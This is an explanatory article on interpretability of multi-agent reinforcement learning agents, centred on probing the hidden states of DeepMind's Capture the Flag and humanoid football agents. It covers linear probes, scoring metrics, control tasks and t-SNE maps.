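# Interpreting what multi-agent reinforcement learning agents represent, from motor control to team play

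## Learning agents that play in teams, and two systems studied from the inside

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. When an agent acts, it receives a number called the reward (a point for a goal, say), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely. Training produces a very large set of numerical weights, and the agent's skill lies somewhere in them. Interpretability researchers try to work out where it lies and in what form, for example whether a network that plays football well represents, in a way a person could recognise, that a teammate has the ball.

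Most of the evidence about agents that play in teams comes from two systems built by the AI laboratory DeepMind. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a video game, work that was published in *Science* in 2019. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained humanoid figures in a physics simulator to play two-against-two football. Both groups examined the agents' networks as well as their scores. Neither system is recent, but such studies are still rare. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still described interpretability in their field as "anecdotal".

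### Policies, memory and ratings

An agent's policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into a probability distribution over actions. If the agent can pass or shoot, the policy might assign 0.9 to passing and 0.1 to shooting, and the agent then samples its action from those probabilities. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1. In Capture the Flag that factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward at the end of a 4,500-step game counts for practically nothing at the start. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return from the present moment on. Researchers can read this estimate at every step to track how well the agent is likely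 to do.

Agents in both games see only part of the game state, a condition known as partial observation. The best action therefore depends on earlier events as well as on what is in view. The usual remedy, as *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activations from one time step to the next. This vector, called the hidden state, is the agent's memory of the game so far. Both DeepMind systems use the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with learned gates that control what the vector keeps and drops. Interpretability researchers tend to examine the hidden state first because anything an agent retains about an opponent who has gone out of view has to pass through it.

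The standard formal model of a cooperating team under these conditions is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No agent sees the whole state of the world. Each agent receives its own observation and picks its own action, the combined actions move the world to a new state, and the team collects one shared reward. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent in a team needs its hidden state not only to remember what it cannot see, as a lone agent does, but also to predict what its teammates are about to do. Both DeepMind games add an opposing team, whose moves each agent must also predict.

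An agent also needs opponents. In self-play it meets copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same rate as it does. Self-play can be unstable, so Jaderberg and colleagues instead trained a population of agents together and drew teammates and opponents from it. Population-based training adds an evolutionary layer to the reinforcement learning that updates each network's weights. From time to time the procedure compares two agents, overwrites the weaker with a copy of the stronger, and randomly perturbs some of the settings that control how the copy learns, such as its learning rate.

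Comparing agents calls for a rating. Elo, which comes from chess, gives each player a number computed from match results, so that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it to teams by adding up the ratings of the teammates:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is blue's total rating minus red's total rating. If each of two blue players is rated 100 points above each of two red players, d is 200 and blue should win about 76% of the time. Summing the ratings assumes that no two players are better together than their separate ratings suggest, which is a limitation in a study of teamwork.

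The remaining tool is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. For each action one takes the probability under P, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and adds up the results:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a))

Suppose P is the policy above, with 0.9 on the pass and 0.1 on the shot, and Q puts 0.5 on each. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37. If Q were closer to P, at 0.8 and 0.2, the result would be about 0.04, and for identical distributions it is zero. The order matters, since D(Q‖P) for the original pair is about 0.51. Researchers in this field use KL divergence during training as a penalty that keeps one distribution near another. After training, they use it to measure how much distributions differ, for instance how much an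 agent's action probabilities change when an opponent is moved to another spot.

### Capture the Flag

Two teams start from bases on opposite sides of a map. A player scores by touching the opposing team's flag, carrying it home and running into their own flag, which must be at its base. A team that only attacks may therefore hold the enemy flag but be unable to score. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once if a member of the owning team touches it, but an opponent can pick it up by touching it and continue the run. The team with the higher score after five minutes wins.

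Each agent in Jaderberg and colleagues' study played this game from a first-person colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. Fifteen times a second, it received a new image and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It had no map, no list of where the other players were and no way to send messages to its teammate. A generator built new mazes for indoor games, and outdoor games took place on a large stock of hilly landscapes, so an agent could not rely on a memorised route. The network had to build from pixels any information about flags, bases or teammates that a researcher might later find in its hidden state.

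Thirty agents trained together in two-against-two games. The matchmaking favoured players of similar Elo, because agents learn little from a match whose outcome is predictable. Training ran for two billion steps, which is about 450,000 games or a little over four years of uninterrupted play. A plain self-play agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, and the discount arithmetic above may explain why. The researchers therefore gave each agent a table of internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged, and used population-based training to adjust those tables to win more matches. They named the resulting agent FTW, "For The Win". Its value function estimates the internal rewards it evolved, and only indirectly its team's chance of winning.

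Inside the agent, an image-processing network feeds two LSTMs that run at different speeds. The fast one updates at every step, and the slow one updates every 5 to 20 steps, or about every 0.33 to 1.33 seconds. Population-based training sets the exact interval. At each step, the fast LSTM produces a probability distribution over a vector of numbers, and the agent computes both its policy and its value estimate from a sample of that distribution. The slow LSTM produces its own distribution over the same vector, without the newest observations, as a forecast for the steps until its next update. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the two distributions. The fast LSTM can still depart from the forecast when new observations make it worthwhile, but the penalty encourages behaviour that is consistent over time. The agent can also write to and read from an external memory. The researchers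 looked for knowledge of the game in the combined hidden states of the two LSTMs.

### Humanoid football

In the football environment of Liu and colleagues, the main difficulty was controlling the body. Agents had no vision to interpret and instead received state features, which made perception easy. These features included the agent's own joint angles and velocities, readings of its balance and acceleration, and the positions and velocities of the ball, the goalposts and the other players relative to its own body. For the other players, the agent received this information only for the hands, feet and pelvis. Each player was a jointed figure with 56 actuated joints. Every 30 milliseconds, its policy chose a target position for each joint, which the simulator converted into forces. A player whose policy chose badly fell over. A training match lasted 45 seconds, or 1,500 such decisions. The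 ball bounced back off the edges of the pitch, there were no fouls, and handling the ball was legal.

An agent that starts from random joint movements will almost never score, so training went through three stages. In the first, networks imitated about an hour and three quarters of motion capture of people acting out football scenes, and the researchers condensed the result into a fixed motor module that turns a short code into human-like movement. In the second, agents practised four drills (following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target), and the researchers distilled each skill into a reusable policy called a drill prior. Agents played the full game only in the third stage. A KL penalty kept their behaviour close to a mixture of the drill priors, and they received simple extra rewards for running towards the ball and sending it towards the goal, but none for cooperating.

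The researchers ran the experiment three times, each with a separate population of 16 players, for 80 billion simulation steps. That took six weeks and, at 30 milliseconds a step, amounts to about 76 years of football. They tracked progress by computing Elo ratings from matches against 13 evaluation agents of varied strength and style, which they kept out of training.

The two systems formed teams differently, which affects what "knowing a teammate" can mean in each. A Capture the Flag match mixed four different agents from the population of 30, so an FTW agent had to play with changing teammates. A football team consisted of two copies of the same agent, so a player's expectations of its teammate only had to fit a copy of itself. The inputs also differ. The football agent observes the ball's position directly, so finding that position in its hidden state is much less of a discovery than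 finding a flag's location in a network that started from pixels.

### What a win rate leaves open

Winning at football does not prove that an agent represents the ball, the goal and the other players, as a simple case from a single-agent game shows. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent for Pong, the early video game of bats and a ball, that completely outplayed its computer opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent but left the ball visible, the agent could no longer return the ball. It had come to depend on the opponent's bat, which moves up and down with the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had marked the ball and both bats as important. This fits the natural assumption that the agent was aiming past its opponent, so looking inside the network had also supported the wrong explanation. *Deep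 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found similar failures in other games. Agents broke down on versions that the researchers had made easier, where people do as well as before or better.

Agents in a team can also win without understanding the game, because teammates can adapt to one another. Tessera and colleagues built a small game in which four agents each choose an action and guess the others' actions, and the team earns reward for correct guesses. Agents that had a recurrent memory and saw their two neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97. Agents with neither memory nor observations still scored 9.23, because they had settled into fixed habits that suited each other. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with players that followed their own fixed policy, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, whether or not the agents had observations.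 The researchers also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and found that even when agents had observations, their actions depended little on those observations or on their hidden states.

In a second run of the experiment, the researchers trained new agents from scratch beside two partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point, so that no prior arrangement could work. This time the recurrent agents learned to identify and predict the cycle, and their actions depended much more on what they had seen. The same architecture could therefore represent its partners, but the first task had not required it to.

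The game is a toy, and the paper is a position paper that criticises badly designed benchmarks. A blind agent would fail in Capture the Flag because the flags move with every new map, and agents there play in mixed teams, so they can't rely on conventions that only work with one partner. It is harder to dismiss the milder worry that a strong team player may make little use of its hidden state, or may follow a cue that usually correlates with its teammate's position, without any difference in its Elo. Tessera and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use specifically to study reasoning about others, and found that networks without memory did nearly as well as recurrent ones.

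### Why teams are harder to interpret than single agents

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in a team game, each agent's policy is part of the environment the others face. Each agent therefore has to adapt to an environment that keeps changing as its teammates and opponents learn, whereas in a single-player game the environment stays fixed. What researchers find in an agent's network may be specific to the partners it was training with at the time. They could find something different in a snapshot from later in training or in a match against unfamiliar opponents.

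Information is also scattered across the team. One player sees the opponent with the flag and another does not, and perhaps neither network represents the situation as a spectator would describe it. It would help to compare an agent's hidden state with the ideal set of beliefs about the world and the other players, given everything the agent has observed. One can sometimes compute these beliefs for a single agent in a small problem. For teams, as Tessera and colleagues note, exact computation is so demanding that practical methods leave the recurrent network to find some approximation. Researchers then have to find out by experiment what the network has learned, without the ideal beliefs to compare it with.

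*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes the problem of credit assignment: a shared reward does not indicate which agent's action was responsible for the outcome. In humanoid football, for example, a goal rewards both teammates, even if one of them had fallen over. A team's success is therefore weak evidence about what any one of its networks contains. To address this, Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built agents whose decisions pass through a layer of human-readable concepts, such as a teammate's orientation. He then overwrote individual concepts and observed whose performance suffered. The method could distinguish teams that coordinate from teams whose members act independently, and could identify "lazy" agents that let the others do the work.

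Researchers are still working on building agents to be readable in this way. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, argue that recurrent hidden states offer limited insight into individual decisions, and train agents that extract a small set of meaningful concepts from their own histories. Poupart and colleagues instead favour explaining ordinary networks after training, arguing that built-in readability often reduces performance and may fail to capture emergent behaviour. Nobody designed the hidden states of the two DeepMind systems to be readable, so any explanation of them has to come after training.

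### Three questions to ask of a trained player

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a fact, such as that the agent's teammate is holding the enemy flag, can be read from the network. The probe is a simple classifier, trained after the agent has been trained, that predicts the fact from the hidden state. If it succeeds well above chance, the fact is decodable. Both DeepMind groups equated this with the agent having "knowledge" of the fact, which stretches the meaning of the word.

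A probe can detect information that plays no part in the agent's decisions, so testing whether the agent uses the fact requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the game or to the network's activations. If changing the information inside the network changes the play in the expected way, such as by sending the agent home to guard its own flag, then the agent uses that information. Hiding the opponent in Pong was an intervention on the game, and it overturned an explanation that the importance maps had seemed to support.

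The third question is how the agents' play compares with that of people. Capture the Flag has a screen and controls that a person can use, so Jaderberg and colleagues could put humans and agents into the same matches, though their reaction times and sharpness of vision differed. No person can steer 56 joints at once, so Liu and colleagues could not use human opponents and instead borrowed statistics used to analyse real football.

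## Reading game facts from an agent's hidden state

Jaderberg and colleagues defined an agent's "knowledge" as whatever a linear probe can predict accurately from its hidden state, and Liu and colleagues adopted the definition for football. The definition sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so knowledge in this sense comes in degrees. Its merit is that anyone with the network and a recording of its games can check a claim made under it.

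### From a recorded game to a probe score

In a simulator, the game engine holds the true state of the game at every step. Researchers write yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" or "Did I see my teammate recently?", and a program answers them for every step of a recorded game. The agent's weights stay fixed while it plays, and the researchers save its hidden state, a vector of activations, at each step with the answers as labels.

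They then fit a probe to some of the rows. Both groups used logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose the hidden state had only two units, with activations 0.8 and −0.3, and the probe had weights 3 and 2 and a constant of −1. The total would be 2.4 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69 that the answer is yes. Fitting changes only w and b, not the agent. The researchers then score the probe on rows they didn't use for fitting.

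The probe is deliberately limited to weighing and adding, because a more powerful classifier could work out a fact for itself from scattered information, and its success would then reflect the classifier as much as the agent. The limit also suits the FTW agent's architecture, since the next operation on the agent's hidden state is itself a linear transformation, which sets the distribution from which the agent samples before choosing an action. If a linear probe can read a fact, the rest of the network could extract it in a single step, although it may not.

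### Scoring facts that are rarely true

Plain accuracy is a poor score for most game facts because many of them are rarely true. If both flags are lying loose on the map in 50 of 1,000 test steps, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time without using any information from the hidden state.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the yes cases and the no cases. The probe that always predicts no gets 0% of the yes cases and 100% of the no cases right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A probe that correctly identifies 40 of the 50 yes cases and 855 of the 950 no cases has success rates of 80% and 90%, which give a balanced accuracy of 85%. Its plain accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% of the probe that always predicts no. It is still unreliable from moment to moment, since 95 of its 135 yes predictions are wrong.

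Both measures depend on the score threshold that separates yes from no, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen yes case a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three yes cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four no cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four no scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The yes case therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83.

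### Flags and bases in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 questions and asked each at five time offsets, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, giving 200 binary features. If a frame is one of the agent's 15 steps a second, the offsets reach about 1.3 seconds in either direction. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations, the number one player meets in 1,000 full games, and weighted the fitting so that rare and common answers counted equally. They used three-fold cross-validation split by episode, training each probe on two thirds of the games and testing it on the remaining third, in rotation, so that no probe could score well by memorising the games it was trained on.

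The researchers cite the state in which both flags are stray as an example of how well the FTW agent represents features related to the past. In this state, carriers from both teams have dropped the flags away from base. The probe on the FTW agent reached an AUC of 91%, against 70% for an agent trained by self-play. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when both flags are stray than to a random moment when they are not.

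The cause of the gap is unclear. The self-play agent trained only with copies of itself, learned from the game's default points instead of evolved rewards, and had a single LSTM instead of a fast and slow pair. Any of these differences could matter, and the published probe scores don't include an agent that differs in only one of these ways. The two agents also play differently, so they probably encounter stray flags in different situations, some of which may be easier to classify.

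The agent also had to work out less for itself than it might seem. The game displays the player's team, shield and flag status on the screen, so the network could learn some flag facts by recognising an indicator in the image and remembering it. At every step the fast LSTM also receives the previous internal reward as an input, and the reward table has separate entries for events such as a teammate picking up the flag. An agent that cannot see its teammate may therefore still receive a reward value that reveals the pickup. This doesn't make the probe results wrong, but a decodable fact about a teammate need not come from watching the teammate or reasoning about where they have gone.

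Jaderberg and colleagues also probed snapshots of the agent from different points in training to see the order in which facts became decodable. Facts about the agent's own base came first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. They describe the early facts as the immediately useful ones. The internal rewards fit that description, because early in training they put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag, and later they shifted towards tagging opponents and preventing captures.

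Visual difficulty could also explain the order in which agents learn these facts. A player starts each game at its own base, and on indoor maps the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue, so colour is enough to identify the base. A teammate is harder to detect because it is a small moving figure that is often out of view. Separating the two explanations would require training agents with the rewards rearranged and checking whether the order of learning changed too.

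Jaderberg and colleagues stress that nobody trained the agents to model these facts, and describe the concepts as emerging purely through reinforcement learning. The agent never saw the labels, but its training included two auxiliary tasks besides winning. One rewarded the network for learning to control changes in the pixels, and the other had it predict upcoming rewards. Both encourage the network to form a richer description of the scene than the policy alone might require. The self-play agent had the same auxiliary tasks, so they cannot explain the difference between 91% and 70%, but they may well have raised both numbers.

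### Three classifiers on the football data

Because the football agent receives positions and velocities instead of pixels, Liu and colleagues could measure how much easier a fact is to read from the hidden state than from the agent's input, a comparison that is difficult in Capture the Flag. They ran one linear classifier on the raw observations and another on the hidden state. The first received five consecutive observations, covering 150 milliseconds of play, so that it could estimate velocities and had a little memory. A third classifier, a two-layer neural network, also used the hidden state and could detect facts encoded nonlinearly.

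They describe 44 features in the text, although their table lists 39. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Fact about the present | Linear, raw observations | Linear, hidden state | Neural network, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agent is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

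Comparing scores within a row is more informative than comparing them across rows, because some facts are harder to predict than others. The linear score for being closest to the ball is 0.23 higher from the hidden state than from raw observations, while the score for a fallen opponent is 0.17 lower. Liu and colleagues call features whose scores rise "emphasised" and those whose scores fall "de-emphasised", and they found that most features were emphasised. Some scores hardly changed, such as the one for whether the agent itself is on the ground, which was already easy to read from the raw observations.

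Being closest to the ball is worth working through, because it shows what the hidden state contributes. Consider only the agent and one teammate. The agent observes the position of the ball relative to its own body, b, and that of its teammate, t. Its distance from the ball is the length of b, and the teammate's distance is the length of b − t. Squaring both and simplifying, the agent is closer exactly when

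b·t < |t|² / 2

The left-hand side multiplies the ball's coordinates by the teammate's. If the ball is 7 metres in front of the agent and the teammate is 10 metres in front, b·t is 70, which is more than 50, so the teammate is closer to the ball. If the teammate is instead 10 metres behind the agent, b·t is −70 and the agent is closer. Moving the ball forward favours the teammate in the first case and the agent in the second. A linear classifier cannot capture this because it has to give the ball's forward coordinate one fixed weight, so its score of 0.65 is expected even though the observations almost completely determine the answer. The football agent has done the multiplication, or an equally effective substitute, somewhere between its inputs and its hidden state.

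Shooting is different because its label depends on the consequences of a kick, which distinguish a shot from a dribble. The agent's own policy partly determines those consequences. The agent computes its next movement from the hidden state, so a probe on that state has access to some of the preparation for the kick. A classifier on five raw observations has to infer that preparation from the body's posture and the ball's motion.

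Whether another player has fallen is easier to read from the observations than from the hidden state. The observations include the position of each other player's pelvis, and a pelvis close to the ground strongly suggests a fall. The small neural network recovers only 0.02 for teammates and 0.01 for opponents, so the information missing from the linear probe's results is not stored in a nonlinear form, or at least not in one that this network could find. Liu and colleagues suggest that whether a player has fallen may matter less to the agent's behaviour. That is possible, but a fallen opponent cannot tackle, and a good player would probably take advantage of that. The agent may have kept related information that is more useful, such as how soon the opponent could reach the ball. The probe scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and an intervention would be needed to find out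 what the agent does when an opponent falls.

### Information present and information easy to read

It is tempting to look at a rise from 0.65 to 0.88 and conclude that the agent knows more about the game than its observations contain. That cannot be right. The network computes its hidden state from the observations it has received and the actions it has taken, so the hidden state cannot carry more information about the game than that history does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In terms of mutual information, for any fact Y about the present state of the game:

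I(Y; hidden state) ≤ I(Y; history)

The best possible classifier given the whole history would therefore do at least as well as the best possible classifier given only the hidden state. A linear classifier can still do much better on the hidden state than on the history, for two separate reasons.

One reason a classifier can do better with the hidden state than with raw observations is that the network has put the information in a more usable form. In the calculation with b and t for the ball, the current observation contains all the positions, and the network arranges them so that a weighted sum gives the answer. The other reason is memory. The hidden state can draw on everything since the start of the match, up to 1,500 steps, while the raw classifier receives only five. If a fact depends on something that happened two seconds ago, the hidden state has had access to input that the raw classifier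 lacks. Memory can hardly explain the result for the nearest player, but it might contribute to the result for shooting.

In Capture the Flag, a weighted sum of pixels would detect most of the 200 features very poorly, so the network must have transformed its input a great deal. The results show less about memory, because some features require the network to remember more than others do, and an average over all of them hides the difference.

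It is still worth measuring how easily a fact can be read from the hidden state, because later layers have limited capacity and need less of it to use a fact in a convenient form. Liu and colleagues call the football representation "efficient" because a simple linear decoder recovers most of the information that the small neural network recovers. The term describes only the format of the information.

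### Gaps in the football comparison

Two kinds of input and two kinds of classifier make four combinations, but the football table includes only three. It omits a neural network applied to the raw observations. If that classifier had scored 0.88 or more on being closest to the ball, the table would show directly that the observations already contained the information and the agent had only changed its form. Without that result, readers have to infer this from the geometry, which they can't do for facts with no simple formula. A strong score would clarify which claim the evidence supports without making the agent's representation less interesting.

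The table also lacks scores from an untrained network, so one cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.65 to 0.88 came from learning football and how much from the architecture. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its recent inputs into its hidden state, and because this mixing is nonlinear, a weighted sum of the hidden state can capture a fact that no weighted sum of the inputs could. The football network also encodes every pair of players before the LSTM and combines these encodings through six learned weighting schemes, called attention heads. This makes relations such as who is nearer to the ball easier to represent even before training. Jaderberg and colleagues did include an untrained, randomly initialised FTW agent in their comparison, but in the text they quote the self-play agent's score and give no number for the untrained one.

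In the football study, time steps from the same games appeared in both the training and test sets. Steps are only 30 milliseconds apart, and a player who falls stays down for many of them, so a test row may be nearly identical to some training rows. A probe can then score well by recognising a particular fall in a particular match, and its score overstates how well it would do in a new match. The overlap affects all three classifiers, which partly protects the comparison between them, but it may not affect them equally. The neural network has more capacity to memorise than the linear probes, and the hidden state may carry slow-changing traces of the match that five raw observations lack. Dividing the data by whole games, as in the Capture the Flag study, would have removed the problem with little extra work.

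The statistical test behind the claim of efficiency does not fully support it. Liu and colleagues compared the linear probe and the neural network on the hidden state with a two-sided t-test, which measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two were equally good. The p-values were 0.90 for the agent being on the ground, 0.55 for the agent being closest to the ball, 0.97 for the teammate being closest and 0.09 for shooting. Since all exceed 0.05, they found no significant difference and inferred that a linear decoder gives access to most of the information. But a high p-value can occur either because there is no difference or because the data are too noisy to reveal one. To argue for equality, one would choose a margin in advance, say 0.02, and show that the difference lies within it.

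The scores are better evidence than the test. In the four rows above, the neural network never beats the linear probe by more than 0.02, a gap that hardly matters in practice. A larger or better-trained classifier might still find more, because a two-layer network gives only a lower bound on the information in the hidden state.

All of these points concern the design in the 2021 preprint, and the version published in *Science Robotics* in 2022 may describe the analysis differently. The points also don't undermine the main qualitative result, that some facts are easier to read from the hidden state than others, since neither a leaky split nor a generous architecture would explain that difference.

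### Control tasks

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the agent learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in work on language models. They paired each real task with a control task whose answers are meaningless. If the real task is to predict a word's part of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Language models don't learn these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control is therefore much better evidence that the model represents parts of speech than one that scores 97% and 95%.

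The idea needs some adaptation for games, because game states are not drawn from a vocabulary of repeated words. One could divide the football pitch into squares, give each square an arbitrary yes or no label, and train a probe to predict the label of the square that contains the ball. If the small neural network predicted these labels nearly as well as it predicted which player is closest to the ball, its score of 0.88 on the closest player would be weaker evidence that the agent represents that fact. The linear probes have less room to memorise, because they have only one weight per hidden unit, and in Capture the Flag those weights had to fit millions of situations.

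Control tasks detect when a probe is expressive enough to learn arbitrary labels, but not when its test examples are too easy, which can happen when the agent's own behaviour determines which situations the probe is tested on.

### Probes that benefit from narrow behaviour

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studied that problem in single agents, using tasks whose hidden information the researcher knows completely. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves between them as symbols arrive. In the simplest task, the symbols are 0s and 1s and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment draws one at random on the rest. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends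 in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

Because the rules are known, the best possible success rate follows from working backwards from the end. Write V(q, r) for the chance of success under perfect play from state q with r steps left, and p for the chance that the agent controls a step. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. Before that,

V(q, r) = p · (V after the best symbol) + (1 − p) · (average V over all symbols)

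In the even-or-odd task with p = 0.5, the agent controls the last step half the time and can then always finish correctly. Otherwise the last step is random and succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, regardless of the earlier steps. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is two thirds of the optimum. Nobody can compute such a maximum for football or Capture the Flag, so it is unclear how much better an agent would play if it represented the game more fully.

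Allchin also trained the same kind of network directly on the true states, with the answers supplied. It learned to track them perfectly, so a later failure to find the state in a reward-trained agent could not be due to the network being too small. The probes themselves used a split by episode, with 70% of episodes for fitting and 30% for testing. The score, called recovery, measures how far a probe gets from the accuracy of always naming the most common state to perfect accuracy:

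recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

If the most common state occurs 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.5.

This formula corrects for an uneven mix of states, but it does not fully protect against narrow behaviour. For example, an agent might keep a five-state machine in state A for 45% of the time and in state B for another 45%, while its network tells A from B perfectly but confuses the other three states with those two. On the agent's own games, the probe is right 90% of the time, and recovery is (0.90 − 0.45)/0.55, or about 0.82. If random symbols drive the machine instead, so that all five states are equally common, a probe of the same network is right only 40% of the time, and recovery falls to (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.25. Recovery is higher in the first test because the agent's own games rarely reach the three states that its network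 confuses with A and B.

A milder form of this did happen when Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata, counting a failure whenever average recovery fell below 0.5. When the probes used the agents' own games, 106 automata failed and 47 passed. When the same frozen networks processed random play instead, ten of the 47 fell below 0.5, so about a fifth of the apparent successes had depended on the agents' habits. Four automata went from failing to passing, for a total of 112 failures. In a separate task, where the agent reads a binary number digit by digit and has to end on a multiple of five, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agent's own play to 0.26 on random play. On average, the agents had visited at least 93% of the states, though very unevenly, so they had not simply avoided certain states. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made less difference than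 changing the games, leaving 103 of the original 106 failures.

Most failures occurred in automata where no symbol ever merges two different states into one, so the agent must keep a running count of everything since the start. Of 103 such automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the other 50. Capture the Flag is arguably closer to the second group, because an agent can often infer a flag's status from the latest event alone. For example, once a dropped flag has returned to base, its location no longer depends on how it was dropped. This loose comparison gives some reason to expect agents to learn flag facts from reward, but little reason to expect the same for facts that require a long running count.

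In the same study, agents rarely played well when the probe failed to read the hidden state. Among the 106 failures, the median agent reached 48% of the best achievable reward, and agents averaged 85% or more on only two automata. An agent can also have knowledge, in the sense of Jaderberg and colleagues, and still play badly. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, for example, the probe read the state well but the agent earned only 41% of the optimum.

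A preliminary extension to language models supports the case for untrained baselines. Allchin turned the tasks into text for Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. On a seven-state counter with short episodes, a probe on one of the smaller models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.14, before the model had been trained on the task. A high score after training would therefore have been almost no evidence of what the model had learned from that training. A randomly initialised football network will start well below 0.87 but above zero, and its actual starting score is unknown.

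Both DeepMind groups probed agents on games that the agents themselves had played, so narrow behaviour could have inflated their results too. By the end of football training, the two teammates seldom crowd the ball, and the one without it often runs upfield. A probe for "teammate is closest to the ball" might then succeed by detecting that the agent itself is running upfield, which its joint angles and velocities reveal. The probe would be right in most of the agent's own games but wrong when an agent ran upfield for some other reason. Feeding the observations of the 13 evaluation agents through the trained player's network would show how many of the 39 listed facts remain readable when another agent makes the decisions. Random play would be a poor test because a humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over.

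## Clusters of hidden states, selective units and recurring behaviours

A probe tests only for information that a researcher has thought to look for. Both DeepMind groups therefore also explored the networks more openly, by mapping which hidden states resemble each other and searching for single units that track one fact. Jaderberg and colleagues also sorted stretches of play into recurring behaviours. Such groupings are easy to overinterpret. Hidden states may cluster because of something the agent learned, because the situations were already alike, or because the analyst picked labels that happen to divide the plot neatly.

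### Maps of the hidden state

A hidden state contains far too many numbers to plot directly. The usual tool for drawing it is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which gives every recorded hidden state a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar states close together. It first converts distances between hidden states into probabilities. Seen from state x_i, another state x_j gets

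p(j|i) ∝ exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²)

The algorithm chooses each width σ_i so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Researchers set this number, the perplexity, and often choose about 30. After averaging the two directions to get one value p_ij per pair, the algorithm computes matching probabilities from the positions y on the map, using a curve with a longer tail:

q_ij ∝ 1 / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)

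t-SNE then moves the points to reduce the KL divergence D(P‖Q). Each pair contributes p·ln(p/q) to that total, so placing close neighbours far apart on the map adds a lot to it. For a pair that was originally far apart, p is almost zero, and the term is negligible wherever the two points land. The map therefore preserves neighbourhoods fairly well but not long distances. In 2016, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed on artificial data that the sizes of t-SNE clusters and the gaps between them can be meaningless, and that pure noise can form convincing clumps at some settings.

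Jaderberg and colleagues mapped the FTW agent's hidden states in this way and coloured each point by the game situation. Points of the same colour clustered together, even though the layout did not use the colours. The clusters matched combinations of flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to respawn (return to play after being tagged).

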